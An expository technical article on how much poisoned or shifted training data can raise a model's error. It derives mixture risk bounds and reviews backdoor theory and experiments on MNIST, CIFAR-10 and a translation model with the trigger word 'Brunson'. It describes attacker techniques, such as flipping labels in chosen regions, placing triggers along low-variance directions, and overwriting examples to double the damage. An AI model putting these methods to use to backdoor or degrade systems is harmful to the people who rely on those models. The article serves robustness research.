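# How much a poisoned or shifted share of the training data can raise a model's expected error

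## The basic bound: risk, mixtures and density ratios

Data poisoning attacks a machine-learning model through its training data. Developers rarely write this data themselves. They collect web pages, reviews, photographs and user reports, often more than anyone could read, and whoever can add to those sources can affect what the model learns. The standard example is a spam filter, which learns from messages that users have sorted. A spammer can send spam padded with harmless words until the filter confuses spam with ordinary mail. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, call an attack "indiscriminate" when it aims to raise the model's error on test inputs in general.

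In a backdoor attack, the attacker has a narrower aim. They add a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of a photograph, to the poisoned examples so that the model learns to give the attacker's chosen answer whenever the trigger appears and to behave normally otherwise. The same situation arises without an attacker when a developer adds a larger dataset from somewhere else to a small, good one.

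In each case a learner trains on a mixture of good data and something else. A few lines of algebra give an upper limit on how much worse this can make it at the task the good data alone would have taught it. The limit depends on the share of bad data in the mixture, and it holds only under conditions that real learners do not always meet.

### Loss and risk

A training distribution is a probability distribution over examples, each of which is an input with its label, such as an email labeled "spam". A loss is a non-negative number that measures how badly a model does on one example. The simplest is the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Here, a loss is "bounded" if it always lies between 0 and 1, as in *Learning and Certification under Instance-targeted Poisoning* (2021).

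The expected risk of a model is its average loss over fresh examples from a stated distribution. Under the 0–1 loss this is the error rate, so a risk of 0.03 means three wrong answers in a hundred on average. A learner cannot compute the expected risk because it does not have the whole distribution, but it can compute the empirical risk, which is the average loss over its training examples. Empirical risk minimisation, a standard idealisation of learning, picks the model with the lowest empirical risk from some class of models.

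### The mixture

Write P for the clean distribution, the one on which the model should do well, and Q for the added component. The learner trains on the mixture

M = (1−ρ)P + ρQ.

Each example from M comes from Q with probability ρ and from P with probability 1 − ρ. The number ρ is the mixing weight, which other papers write as ε, η or δ.

The statistician Peter Huber introduced this model in 1964 for a simpler problem, estimating a single quantity from repeated measurements. Most of the errors follow a normal distribution, but a fraction of the readings are gross mistakes whose distribution is unknown. Even mild contamination of this kind can ruin the ordinary average as an estimate. Hampel (1992), in *Introduction to Huber (1964) Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, credits Huber's paper with the first comprehensive mathematical definitions of what it means for a statistical model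 to hold only approximately.

Machine learning papers use the formula almost unchanged. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Kundu and colleagues, 2023) applies it to backdoors, where Q consists of clean inputs shifted by a fixed trigger and all relabelled with the attacker's target class. Other papers place no restriction on Q, which makes the model attractive for security because a bound that holds for every Q holds whatever data the attacker adds. The model still assumes that the clean part of the mixture is a faithful sample of P, so the attacker can add data but cannot remove clean data.

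### Two inequalities

Take any model h and any non-negative loss. Because M is a weighted blend, the risk on M is the same weighted blend of risks:

R_M(h) = (1−ρ) R_P(h) + ρ R_Q(h).

Neither term on the right can be negative. Drop the second and divide by 1−ρ, and the result is a bound on the clean risk:

R_P(h) ≤ R_M(h) / (1−ρ).

Drop the first term instead and divide by ρ, and the result is its mirror image:

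R_Q(h) ≤ R_M(h) / ρ.

Suppose a model has a 2% error rate on a mixture with ρ = 0.1. Its error rate is then at most 2.22% on the clean distribution P and at most 20% on the added component Q. The model reaches the first bound when it makes no errors on Q and the second when it makes no errors on P, so it can't reach both at once.

The same result follows from densities in a slightly more general form. At any point z, the density of the mixture is m(z) = (1−ρ)p(z) + ρq(z), which is at least (1−ρ)p(z). The density ratio p(z)/m(z) therefore never exceeds 1/(1−ρ), and it reaches that value only where q(z) = 0. So the average of any non-negative quantity under P, not only a loss against the true labels, is at most 1/(1−ρ) times its average under M. Wang and colleagues apply this argument to the gap between a trained model's predicted probability and the best possible prediction on the mixture,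 with a factor of 1/(1−ρ) for clean inputs and 1/ρ for inputs with the trigger. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) uses the clean-input bound with ρ = 1/n, where n is the number of training examples, so the factor is 1/(1−1/n), or about 1.001 for a thousand examples.

As ρ falls, the clean factor approaches 1, because a mixture with little poison is nearly P itself, while the mirror factor grows without limit. Under the 0–1 loss, a model that gets every poisoned example wrong adds at most ρ to its mixture risk, so when ρ is tiny, a low mixture risk carries almost no information about the model's error on poisoned inputs. The mirror bound is informative only when R_M is below ρ. Above that it is vacuous, which should not reassure someone worried about a backdoor, because the bound no longer guarantees that the model has learned the attacker's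 behaviour but does not show that it has failed to learn it either.

Zhang, Zhang and He (2026) check the clean factor directly in *Split Conformal Interval Length Under Huber Contamination*. They study a method that puts an interval around each prediction and uses held-out data to make the interval wide enough to miss the truth in at most, say, 10% of cases. A miss is a 0–1 loss, so the inequality applies. If the held-out data come from a mixture, aiming for a miss rate of 10% × (1−ρ) on the mixture keeps the clean miss rate within 10%. With a fifth of the data contaminated, that means aiming for 8%. Zhang and colleagues prove that no higher target is safe in general. Their counterexample is the equality case above, a Q whose values sit exactly at the prediction, so that the interval never misses them. They also simulated this kind of contamination at 191 levels from zero to 95%. With the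 correction, average coverage of clean test points stayed between 89.7% and 90.4%, against a target of 90%, so the bound has almost no slack in its worst case.

### From an inequality to a guarantee

So far the bound takes the mixture risk as given. To turn it into a promise about learning, suppose that the losses lie between 0 and 1 and that the learner finds the model f with the lowest possible risk on M. Let g be the best model in the same class on clean data. Then:

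R_P(f) ≤ R_M(f) / (1−ρ), by the clean inequality;

R_M(f) ≤ R_M(g), because f minimises the mixture risk;

R_M(g) ≤ (1−ρ) R_P(g) + ρ, because g can lose at most 1 on each example from Q.

Chained together, these give

R_P(f) ≤ R_P(g) + ρ/(1−ρ).

The learner's clean risk exceeds the best clean risk by at most ρ/(1−ρ), the ratio of poisoned to clean examples. With one poisoned example for every 99 clean ones, the bound is 1/99, or just over one percentage point.

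An attacker can reach this limit by choosing a region of inputs that holds a share ρ/(1−ρ) of the clean probability, copying the clean inputs in that region, and reversing their labels. In the mixture, the region's clean examples have total weight (1−ρ) × ρ/(1−ρ) = ρ, and so do the poisoned copies. Since right and wrong labels have equal weight, a minimiser of the mixture risk may choose either, and if it chooses the wrong ones it errs on the whole region. This weakness is not specific to risk minimisation. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, recall from earlier work that ρ/(1−ρ) is the lowest error any deterministic rule can guarantee against a closely related adversary.

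### How much poison a tolerance allows

A developer can run the guarantee backwards. Suppose that near-clean performance means a clean risk within τ of the best. The guarantee delivers this whenever ρ/(1−ρ) ≤ τ, which rearranges to

ρ ≤ τ/(1+τ).

For a tolerance of half a percentage point, τ = 0.005, the largest share is 0.005/1.005, or about 0.4975%, which is 4,975 poisoned examples in a training set of a million. A tolerance of a tenth of a point allows 999, and one point allows 9,900.

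| Mixing weight ρ | Poisoned examples per million | Clean factor 1/(1−ρ) | Mirror factor 1/ρ | Largest excess clean risk ρ/(1−ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 1 | 1.000001 | 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |
| 0.0001 | 100 | 1.0001 | 10,000 | 0.01% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 1.001 | 1,000 | 0.10% |
| 0.004975 | 4,975 | 1.005 | 201 | 0.50% |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 1.010 | 100 | 1.01% |
| 0.05 | 50,000 | 1.053 | 20 | 5.26% |
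| 0.1 | 100,000 | 1.111 | 10 | 11.1% |
| 0.2 | 200,000 | 1.25 | 5 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 500,000 | 2 | 2 | 100% |

The excess is very nearly ρ when ρ is small, but it grows much faster than ρ as the share increases. At ρ = 1/3 it is 50 points, so the bound guarantees only that a two-way classifier will match a coin toss, and by ρ = 1/2 the bound is vacuous.

The permitted count grows in proportion to n, so an attacker who can plant at most a hundred examples threatens clean performance less as the dataset grows. The possible excess is about one percentage point in a set of 10,000 and a hundredth of a point in a set of a million. The mirror factor for the same hundred examples rises from 100 to 10,000, so the bound on poisoned inputs loosens as the guarantee on ordinary inputs tightens.

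### What the guarantee takes for granted

The third step of the chain bounded the loss by 1. If the bound is B instead, the excess can reach Bρ/(1−ρ), and if the loss is unbounded, the argument gives no limit on the excess. This matters because most practical learners minimise a smoother surrogate loss instead of the error rate, which is computationally hard to minimise directly. For example, the hinge loss of a support vector machine, a common linear classifier, keeps growing the further an example lies on the wrong side of the boundary, so a few extreme examples can strongly affect the trained classifier.

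Suya and colleagues measure the attacker's budget as the number of poisoned examples per clean example, which is exactly ρ/(1−ρ), and call an attack effective only if it adds more error than that ratio. The guarantee implies that, apart from sampling error, no attack can be effective against a learner that truly minimises the error rate. It does not cover the linear support vector machine they tested. When they added three poisoned examples per hundred clean ones, its error rose by more than 30 percentage points on the Enron spam data but by less than four on two pairs of handwritten digits, so learners outside the guarantee are not always this vulnerable.

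If the learner's mixture risk is within γ of the lowest possible, the same chain gives an excess of at most (ρ+γ)/(1−ρ). A small optimisation failure therefore adds γ/(1−ρ) to the bound, which is only slightly more than γ when ρ is small. For a large neural network, however, nobody knows γ. The bound also compares the learner only with the best clean model in its class, and that model may itself be poor.

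Sampling error also raises the bound, which leaves room for less poison. *Learning and Certification under Instance-targeted Poisoning* calls a training set ε-representative when, for every model in the class, the empirical risk is within ε of the expected risk. If the sample from M has this property, the model with the lowest empirical risk is within 2ε of the lowest mixture risk, because the sample may understate one model's risk by ε and overstate another's by ε. The excess bound becomes (ρ+2ε)/(1−ρ). With τ = 0.005, a sampling error of ε = 0.001 lowers the permitted number of poisoned examples in a million from 4,975 to 2,985.

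For neural networks, a bound of this kind can be much looser. *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack* (2024) gives one for networks of fixed depth and width. With high probability, the clean error is at most (4−2α)/(1−α) times the error on the poisoned training set, plus a sampling term that shrinks like 1/√n, where α is the largest poisoned share among training examples with the target label. Even with no poison, the multiplier is 4, compared with 1 in the mixture bound. If the network fits its training set perfectly, only the sampling term remains, but if it gets 2% of the training set wrong, the bound is at least 8%.

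For linear learners with a surrogate loss, results about distributions need more conditions to carry over to finite samples. Suya and colleagues prove that the damage from the best attack on a sample approaches that from the best attack on the distribution if empirical losses converge to expected losses across the whole model class, the loss has enough curvature to have a single minimum, and small changes in the model's parameters make only small changes in its risk.

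Finally, the guarantee covers only the average error on test inputs from P. An input with a backdoor trigger typically comes from Q, where only the mirror bound applies. Even within P, the extra errors could be concentrated in one group. If the bound allows an excess of half a percentage point, the model could make one extra error in every two hundred inputs, scattered at random, or it could get everything wrong for one group of users who send one input in two hundred.

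### Fixed and random counts

A mixing weight is a probability, but the number of examples an attacker plants is a count. The usual shorthand ρ = k/n, where k of the n examples are poisoned, doesn't specify which of two models is meant.

In Huber's model each example comes from Q with probability ρ, independently of the others, so the number of poisoned examples follows a binomial distribution with mean ρn and standard deviation √(nρ(1−ρ)). For a million examples and ρ = 0.004975, the mean is 4,975 and the standard deviation about 70, so the count is nearly always within a few per cent of its mean. In small samples the count varies more relative to its mean. With a thousand examples and ρ = 0.005, the mean is 5, but about 3% of training sets contain ten or more poisoned examples. With ρ = 1/n, the natural setting for a single poisoned example, about 37% of training sets contain none.

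Zhang and colleagues report how many points such coin flips replaced in their own experiments. At a contamination level of 10%, four draws on a dataset with 1,670 calibration points replaced 183, 161, 144 and 161 of them, or between 8.6% and 11%. They also ran a version that replaced a fixed number of points at randomly chosen positions. Once the number of replaced points is known, the random scheme is identical to the fixed one. Their error bound for the fixed scheme keeps the terms that depend on contamination and drops the term that came from random variation in the count.

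*Confidence regions and minimax rates in outlier-robust estimation on the probability simplex* (2019) calls the version with at most ρn outliers "Huber's deterministic contamination". It compares a random number of outliers at weight ρ with a fixed limit of 2ρn. The limit is doubled because a binomial count almost never reaches twice its mean once the mean is large. An estimator that works under the fixed limit therefore also works with the random number, up to constant factors and a small remainder.

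The guarantee is simpler when the number of poisoned examples is fixed. If a training set contains n−k clean examples and k poisoned ones, its average loss is a weighted mean of the average losses on the two parts, so the three-step chain applies directly to the training data. A learner that minimises the empirical error therefore has an error on the clean training examples at most k/(n−k) above that of the best model for them, and this bound is deterministic. For 4,975 poisoned examples in a million, it is 0.5%. Only the step from those clean examples to fresh inputs requires sampling theory.

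Who picks the positions matters more than whether the count is random. Blanc and colleagues describe a series of increasingly powerful adversaries. Huber's adversary fixes the distribution Q of the bad examples in advance. A "malicious" adversary writes each bad example with knowledge of the earlier ones, but coin tosses still decide which positions it gets. A "nasty" adversary sees the whole clean dataset before choosing which examples to overwrite. The number it overwrites is binomial, or exactly ρn rounded down in the fixed-rate variant. *Error bounds of Median-of-means estimators with VC-dimension* (2024) describes a similar attacker under the name "strong contamination", who knows the clean sample and the estimator and may alter up to a fixed number of points.

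An attacker who chooses which examples to overwrite can do roughly twice the damage of one who only adds examples. An attacker who only adds must match every correct label in a region with a wrong one. Overwriting removes a correct label and inserts a wrong one at the same time, so relabelling just over half of the region is enough. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) gives a construction in which a budget slightly above ε/2 forces empirical risk minimisation to an error of at least ε. This does not contradict the mixture guarantee, because the clean examples that survive such an attack are no longer a representative sample of P. In the million-example dataset, overwriting a little over 2,500 examples is enough to use up a tolerance of half a percentage point, which would absorb 4,975 examples if the attacker could only add them.

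## A backdoored classifier with a fixed share of poisoned data

The guarantee for clean inputs holds whatever the attacker adds, so we cannot use it to explain why one backdoor works better than another. Wang and colleagues analyse one kind of attack in more detail. Each input is a list of numbers with a label of 0 or 1. The trigger is a fixed vector η and the attacker's target label is 0, so Q is P with η added to every input and every label set to 0. The attacker has no access to the training procedure, and the poisoned share ρ stays the same as the dataset grows.

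Wang and colleagues bound the error on both clean and triggered inputs. Their bounds depend on the poisoned share, how well the learner fits the mixture M, and how much the clean and triggered inputs overlap.

### Statistical risk

The learner in this setting estimates a probability. Let b_P(x) be the true probability that a clean input x has label 1. This function is the Bayes-optimal predictor for P, because no other function of the input predicts clean labels better. The statistical risk of a learned model f̂ is its average distance from that function:

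S_P(f̂) = the average of ℓ(f̂(X), b_P(X)) over clean inputs X and over random training sets.

The loss ℓ might be the absolute difference between the two probabilities, or its square.

An ordinary loss compares the model's output with the labels, which are partly random. Suppose 30% of clean inputs of some type have label 1. A model that outputs 0.3 for them has zero statistical risk on those inputs, although its squared error against the labels averages 0.21. Under squared loss, the statistical risk equals the ordinary risk minus this unavoidable error from the labels' randomness. The statistical risk also limits the error rate. If the model answers 1 whenever f̂ exceeds one half, then by a standard result its error rate exceeds the lowest possible rate by at most twice the average absolute distance between f̂ and the true probability of label 1.

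S_Q and S_M are the same quantity for the other two distributions, each measured against that distribution's Bayes-optimal predictor. Every label in Q is 0, so b_Q is 0 everywhere and S_Q measures how far the model's outputs are from 0 on triggered inputs. S_M measures the distance from b_M, the best predictor for the mixture.

The basic inequality between clean risk and mixture risk does not carry over directly, because it compares risks measured against the same labels. Here the target changes with the distribution, so S_P and S_M are measured against two different functions, and the proof has to account for the gap between them.

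### How poison moves the target

Bayes' rule gives b_M. At an input x, clean examples have weight (1−ρ)p(x) and poisoned ones ρq(x), and the poisoned ones never have label 1. Hence

b_M(x) = (1−ρ)p(x) b_P(x) / [(1−ρ)p(x) + ρq(x)].

Wang, Li and Wong (2026), in *DSA*, derive the equivalent formula for the probability of the attacker's chosen class, with any number of classes. The poisoned weight ρq(x) appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so poison can only raise that probability.

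In the two-class version, b_M(x) is b_P(x) multiplied by the chance that an example found at x is clean. For an input with b_P(x) = 0.9 and a poisoned share of 0.2, b_M(x) is also 0.9 if triggered inputs never occur at x. If clean and triggered inputs are equally dense there, b_M(x) falls to 0.72, and the best answer is still 1. If triggered inputs are four times as dense, it falls to 0.45, and a learner that fits the mixture perfectly gives the attacker's answer to clean inputs at x.

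The gap between the two targets is

b_P(x) − b_M(x) = b_P(x) · ρq(x)/m(x),

where m(x) is the density of the mixture.

### The upper bound, step by step

The proof requires a loss that changes only gradually when its target changes: |ℓ(a, b) − ℓ(a, b′)| ≤ C|b − b′|^α for some constant C and some α between 0 and 1. The absolute difference satisfies this with C = 1 and α = 1, and the squared difference between two probabilities satisfies it with C = 2 and α = 1.

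The first step swaps the clean target for the poisoned one. At every input,

ℓ(f̂, b_P) ≤ ℓ(f̂, b_M) + C|b_P − b_M|^α.

The second step averages both sides over clean inputs. The loss against b_M is non-negative, so its average over P is at most 1/(1−ρ) times its average over M, which is S_M(f̂). This gives

S_P(f̂) ≤ S_M(f̂)/(1−ρ) + C × (the average of |b_P − b_M|^α over clean inputs).

The third step bounds the last term, which no longer involves the learner. Since α is at most 1, the average of the gap raised to the power α is no larger than the average gap raised to that power, so a bound on the average gap is enough. Write λ for the share of clean examples with label 1, ν₁ for the density of their inputs, and μ₁ and μ₀ for the mean inputs of the two classes. Then

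average gap = ∫ λν₁(x) · ρq(x)/m(x) dx.

Wang and colleagues split the inputs at a distance of ‖η‖/2 from μ₁, measured along the direction of the trigger, where ‖η‖ is the trigger's length.

- Beyond the cut, the poisoned fraction ρq/m is at most 1. The contribution is at most λ times the probability that a clean class-1 input strays half a trigger length from its own mean.
- Within the cut, λν₁ is at most p, and m is at least (1−ρ)p, so the integrand is at most ρq/(1−ρ). The contribution is at most ρ/(1−ρ) times the probability that a triggered input lands near μ₁.

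An input that lands near μ₁ after moving a full trigger length must have started at least half a length behind it. If it came from class 1, it began at least half a length from its own mean. An input from class 0 needs more care, because the mean of class 0 may itself lie behind μ₁, and then an ordinary class-0 input could arrive there without having strayed at all. The theorem excludes this by requiring

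‖η‖ ≥ 4 cos(η, μ₁−μ₀) ‖μ₁−μ₀‖,

where the cosine is that of the angle between the trigger and the line from the class-0 mean to the class-1 mean. Under this condition, a class-0 input must have started at least a quarter of a length from its own mean.

Let h_i(r) be the probability that a clean input from class i lies at least r from its class mean along the trigger's direction, and let H be the larger of h₀(‖η‖/4) and h₁(‖η‖/4). The two contributions add up to at most H/(1−ρ), which gives the bound for clean inputs:

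S_P(f̂) ≤ S_M(f̂)/(1−ρ) + C(H/(1−ρ))^α.

For triggered inputs the same steps give

S_Q(f̂) ≤ S_M(f̂)/ρ + C(H/ρ)^α.

### The overlap term

The second term in each bound is the overlap term. H is the probability that a clean input lies far enough along the trigger's direction to be mistaken for a triggered one, or the reverse. C and α convert a difference between targets into a difference in loss. The factor 1/(1−ρ) or 1/ρ arises the same way as in the basic inequalities.

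If every clean input lies less than a quarter of a trigger length from its mean, H is zero and so is the term. More generally, the average gap is zero when clean and triggered inputs never coincide, because the integrand in its formula contains both densities and is zero wherever either is zero. Every example at a clean input's location is then clean, so b_M equals b_P there, and a flexible enough model can learn both tasks without conflict. More training data cannot remove an overlap, because the conflicting labels are part of the distribution.

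The published term is a loose estimate of the gap. It does not shrink to zero as ρ does, because the proof replaces the poisoned fraction ρq/m with 1 beyond the cut, which leaves a contribution that does not depend on ρ. The argument for inputs within the cut also works for all inputs at once, and it shows that the average gap is at most ρ/(1−ρ), whatever the trigger. For clean inputs, one can therefore replace H/(1−ρ) with ρ/(1−ρ) when that is smaller. For triggered inputs, the same argument shows only that the average of b_M is at most 1, which is true of any probability.

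### The lower bound

When the two kinds of input do overlap, a learner that fits the mixture well must be wrong about at least one of them. Wang and colleagues prove this for clean densities that fall with distance from the class mean. Let G be the smallest density of class 1 within a small fixed distance of μ₁ − η. The trigger carries an input from that point exactly onto the class-1 mean, where it sits among clean class-1 inputs with label 0. Suppose also that the loss between two probabilities a and b is at least a constant times |a − b|^β, for some β ≥ 1. Then

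S_P(f̂) ≥ C₁(ρG)^β − C₂ S_M(f̂)^(α/β),

S_Q(f̂) ≥ C₁((1−ρ)G)^β − C₂ S_M(f̂)^(α/β).

The proof swaps the targets in the other direction. A model close to b_M must be far from b_P wherever b_M and b_P are far apart. As the learner improves on the mixture, the subtracted term shrinks, but the gap between b_M and b_P remains.

Where a few poisoned examples fall among many clean ones, the best predictor for the mixture predicts the clean labels. The lower bound on damage to clean performance is therefore proportional to ρ^β and shrinks as the share falls, while the bound on the backdoor's error rises toward its full value. C₁ and C₂ depend on the clean distribution, and the theorem gives no values for them, so the lower bound shows how the risks scale but cannot be used to calculate an error rate.

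### How long a trigger has to be

Wang and colleagues call an attack successful if, as n grows, both S_P and S_Q for the poisoned model stay within a constant multiple of the clean risk of a model trained on clean data. That clean risk falls as n grows, but the overlap for a fixed trigger does not, so the trigger must lengthen with n for the attack to succeed.

For Gaussian classes they find how fast. Suppose the clean model's risk falls like n^(−γ) and both classes have the same covariance. Along the direction in which the data vary least, with variance σ, the probability of straying a quarter of a trigger length falls roughly like exp(−‖η‖²/(32σ)). Under squared loss it keeps up with n^(−γ) if

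‖η‖² ≥ 32σγ ln n.

By the lower bound, the attack fails if the trigger's squared length is below a smaller multiple of ln n. The squared length must therefore grow like ln n, which is slow. A typical rate is γ = 1/2 in two dimensions, for a smooth target and a learner that averages over neighbouring examples. If σ is also 1/2, a trigger of length √(8 ln n) is long enough, or 6.1 for a hundred examples and 10.5 for a million.

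According to the theorem, the attacker's best choice is the direction of least variance. The proof shows only that this direction minimizes the bounds, which suggests but does not establish that it minimizes the risks at every sample size.

The extreme case is a direction in which the clean data do not vary, such as a corner pixel that is black in every photograph. Any change to that pixel, however faint, separates triggered inputs from clean ones. H is then zero for a trigger of any positive length, so the overlap term disappears and the theorem implies that every such attack succeeds. Wang and colleagues offer this as an explanation for why backdoors can work with triggers that people cannot see, since image data typically barely vary in many directions.

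*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* criticizes the definition of a "successful" attack because its constant may be very large, in which case an attack can count as successful without any useful limit on its error. The factor 1/ρ is one such constant. It doesn't affect the rate while ρ stays fixed, but the proof gives no result for a share that shrinks to zero as n grows.

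### Is the poisoned problem as easy to learn?

The results about trigger length also depend on the assumption that S_M for the poisoned model shrinks at the same rate as S_P for the clean one, meaning that the mixture is about as easy to learn as the clean task. Without this assumption, the upper bounds are not very informative, because the first term of each is a multiple of S_M.

Wang and colleagues defend the assumption by pointing out that the learner treats M like any other distribution. If b_P and b_M belong to the same broad class of smooth functions, standard theory gives the same rate for both. This argument is reasonable when n is very large and the trigger is fixed, but at a realistic sample size, a tiny trigger can make the mixture much harder to learn.

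Suppose that all clean inputs lie on a horizontal line and the trigger lifts them by 0.01. A learner that averages the labels of all examples within a distance of about 0.5 cannot distinguish the two groups. With ρ = 0.2, near the centre of class 1, it averages four labels of 1 for every label of 0 and outputs about 0.8 for both clean and triggered inputs. It therefore assigns both to class 1, which is correct for the clean inputs but means the backdoor fails. The backdoor starts to work only when there are enough examples for the learner to average over distances below 0.01. The theorem shows that a trigger of any length works with enough data, but it does not specify how much is enough.

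### The bound in the paper's own simulation

Wang and colleagues test the theory on two-dimensional Gaussian data. Class 1 is centred at (−3, 0) and class 0 at (3, 0). The classes are equally common, and the variance is 3 horizontally and 1/2 vertically. n is 100 and ρ is 0.2. The triggers have length 1, 3 or 5 and point at 0°, 45°, 90°, 135° or 180° from the direction from class 0 to class 1.

The class means are 6 apart, so the theorem requires a length of at least 24 times the cosine of the angle. At 0° this is 24 and at 45° about 17, so none of the triggers at those angles qualifies. At 90° the cosine is zero, and at 135° and 180° it is negative, so every length qualifies. (The lemma in the published proof, as worded, would need the absolute value of the cosine, but the theorem uses only one side of the lemma's set, and for that side the signed condition is enough.)

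The excluded trigger angles work poorly for the attacker. For example, a trigger of length 5 at 0° moves a typical class-0 input to (−2, 0), deep inside class 1. Clean class-1 examples outweigh these shifted inputs by four to one, so a model that fits the mixture of clean and poisoned data well still predicts class 1 there.

An orthogonal (90°) trigger points along the direction of least variance, where the standard deviation is about 0.707. The probability that a data point lies at least a quarter of the trigger's length from the mean in this direction is 0.289 for length 3 and 0.077 for length 5. The table lists the resulting overlap terms for absolute loss alongside the true average gaps from numerical integration.

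| Orthogonal trigger | Length 3 | Length 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of straying, H | 0.289 | 0.077 |
| Overlap term for clean inputs, H/(1−ρ) | 0.361 | 0.096 |
| True average gap on clean inputs | 0.006 | 0.00008 |
| Overlap term for triggered inputs, H/ρ | 1.44 | 0.39 |
| True average gap on triggered inputs | 0.025 | 0.0003 |

At a trigger length of 3, the bound on triggered inputs is vacuous, because two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1. The clean term, 0.361, is a weaker bound than the 0.25 that ρ/(1−ρ) gives for any trigger. At length 5, the clean term is informative but weak. It must be doubled to convert it into an error rate, and it then allows an error up to 19 percentage points above the 4.2% minimum possible on these overlapping classes, even if the learner fits the mixture perfectly. The clean term falls below 0.01 only at a length of about 7.5, which is more than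 ten standard deviations.

Most of this slack comes from simplifications in the proof. The quarter length covers triggers that point partly from one class towards the other, but a half length is enough for an orthogonal trigger. Keeping the half length and the original weights λ and ρ/(1−ρ) gives clean overlap terms of 0.025 and 0.0003, about four times the true gaps.

Wang and colleagues trained a kernel smoother, which averages nearby labels and gives closer ones more weight. They repeated each experiment 20 times with 1,000 test inputs. They published the error rates only as a plot on a logarithmic scale, so a comparison can use only the overall pattern. Longer triggers reduced the error on both clean and triggered inputs. The error on triggered inputs varied strongly with the angle and was lowest at 90°. The error on clean inputs changed little with the angle but was somewhat higher at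 small angles.

Where the bound applies, it ranks the triggers correctly but greatly overstates the size of their effect. For triggers of length 5, the clean overlap term is 0.10 at 90°, 0.43 at 135° and 0.59 at 180°, and the terms for triggered inputs are four times as large. With the 90° trigger, the true gaps would add less than 0.1 percentage points to either error rate, so nearly all the error beyond the unavoidable part must come from learning with only a hundred examples, about twenty of them poisoned.

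### Images

Wang and colleagues ran a test on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They set a 2 × 2 pixel patch in the lower-right corner to a brightness of 5 on a scale from 0 to 255 and varied the poisoned share of the training data.

| Poisoned share ρ | 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 50% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 99% | 98% | 98% | 98% | 98% | 94% | 91% | 42% |
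| Accuracy on triggered inputs (attacker's label) | 41% | 92% | 98% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Clean factor 1/(1−ρ) | 1.001 | 1.01 | 1.05 | 1.11 | 2 | 10 | 20 | 100 |

With half the training data poisoned, the guarantee that covers every possible poison distribution Q is vacuous, yet the classifier's accuracy on clean images was 98%. The trigger is in the corner of the image, which is almost always black in MNIST, so clean and triggered images hardly overlap. The bound on clean risk therefore reduces to the mixture risk times 1/(1−ρ), where ρ is the poisoned share. At 50% this factor is 2, so the bound stays small when the mixture risk is small. At 99% the factor is 100, and accuracy collapsed. Because the training set stayed the same size throughout, raising the poisoned share also added poisoned images and removed clean ones, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of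 these changes.

A second test kept the poisoned share at 5% and varied the brightness of the patch. At brightness 30, a residual network (a common type of image classifier) scored 99% on both clean and triggered digits. At brightness 1, it scored 82% on clean digits and 72% on triggered ones. Wang and colleagues take this as support for their claim that larger triggers work better, but it is hard to reconcile with the result that a trigger of any length suffices in an unused direction.

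The problem appears to be the assumption that the learner minimises its error on the mixture of clean and poisoned data. The poisoned network's error on the mixture was about 0.95 × 18% + 0.05 × 28%, or 18.5%. A network that ignored the poison and kept its 99% accuracy on clean digits would have had a mixture error of at most 6%, so training ended far from the best available fit. This explains how 5% poison could lower clean accuracy by 17 points, when a learner that minimised its error on the mixture would lose at most 5.3.

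The evidence on direction is weaker. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, Wang and colleagues compared a plain patch with three subtler attacks. The subtler attacks made larger changes, relative to each dimension's standard deviation, in dimensions with low variance. But dividing by a small standard deviation makes any change look large, so some of this pattern would appear even if an attack altered all dimensions equally.

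The theory extends to generative models, but only for triggers in an unused direction. The trigger word "Brunson" made a translation model output the attacker's chosen word more than 96% of the time, and a standard measure of translation quality fell by 0.3%.

### Trigger strength in training and in use

Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker uses the same trigger during and after training. In practice, an attacker may be able to put a strong trigger in the training data but only a weak one in later inputs, such as a small sticker on a road sign. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) study this case in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* for linear classifiers on Gaussian data with about as many dimensions as examples. They hold the later trigger fixed and vary the strength s of the training trigger.

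Clean accuracy rises with s, as the overlap argument suggests. Attack success rises and then falls. Under squared loss, the classifier's weight on the trigger's direction is proportional to s/(B + Ds²), where B and D are positive constants. If the training trigger is very strong, the classifier can fit the poisoned examples with a small weight, which is too small for the weaker test trigger to change the answer. Flynn and colleagues saw the same rise and fall in a residual network trained on two CIFAR-10 classes with 5% poison. They also found that the direction of least variance was the most effective, which agrees with the earlier theorem.

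The gain in clean accuracy from a stronger training trigger depends on having limited data. A stronger trigger lets the classifier put more weight on the real difference between the classes, which then stands out better from sampling noise. In a linear classifier for the two CIFAR-10 classes, with about one dimension for every three examples, this noise made up about 20% of the variance of the classifier's score. With unlimited data the noise vanishes, and clean accuracy no longer depends on the trigger's strength once the trigger is strong.

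A stronger trigger can also make up for a smaller share of poisoned data. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) calculates how much stronger the trigger must be for a single artificial neuron trained on unlimited Gaussian data. If the neuron is linear, the strength needed for a given success rate grows like 1/√ρ as the poisoned share ρ shrinks, so an attacker with a hundredth of the poison needs a trigger ten times as strong. If the neuron also has a quadratic part that has adapted to the trigger's direction, the strength grows only like ρ^(−1/4), and the same attacker needs a trigger about 3.2 times as strong. In tests on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of clothing images, networks that learned their own features could be backdoored with a weaker trigger than networks with frozen features at every poisoned share.

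These neurons cannot fit the mixture perfectly, so even a very strong trigger sometimes fails. For classes as far apart as those in Wang and colleagues' simulation, the highest possible success rate under the formula is just under 99% for both kinds of neuron. Clean accuracy changes only in proportion to ρ², because to first order the poison shifts the decision boundary so that one class gains as much accuracy as the other loses. Halving the poisoned share therefore cuts the loss of clean accuracy to about a quarter, while the worst-case limit ρ/(1−ρ) falls only by about half.

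## One poisoned example among n

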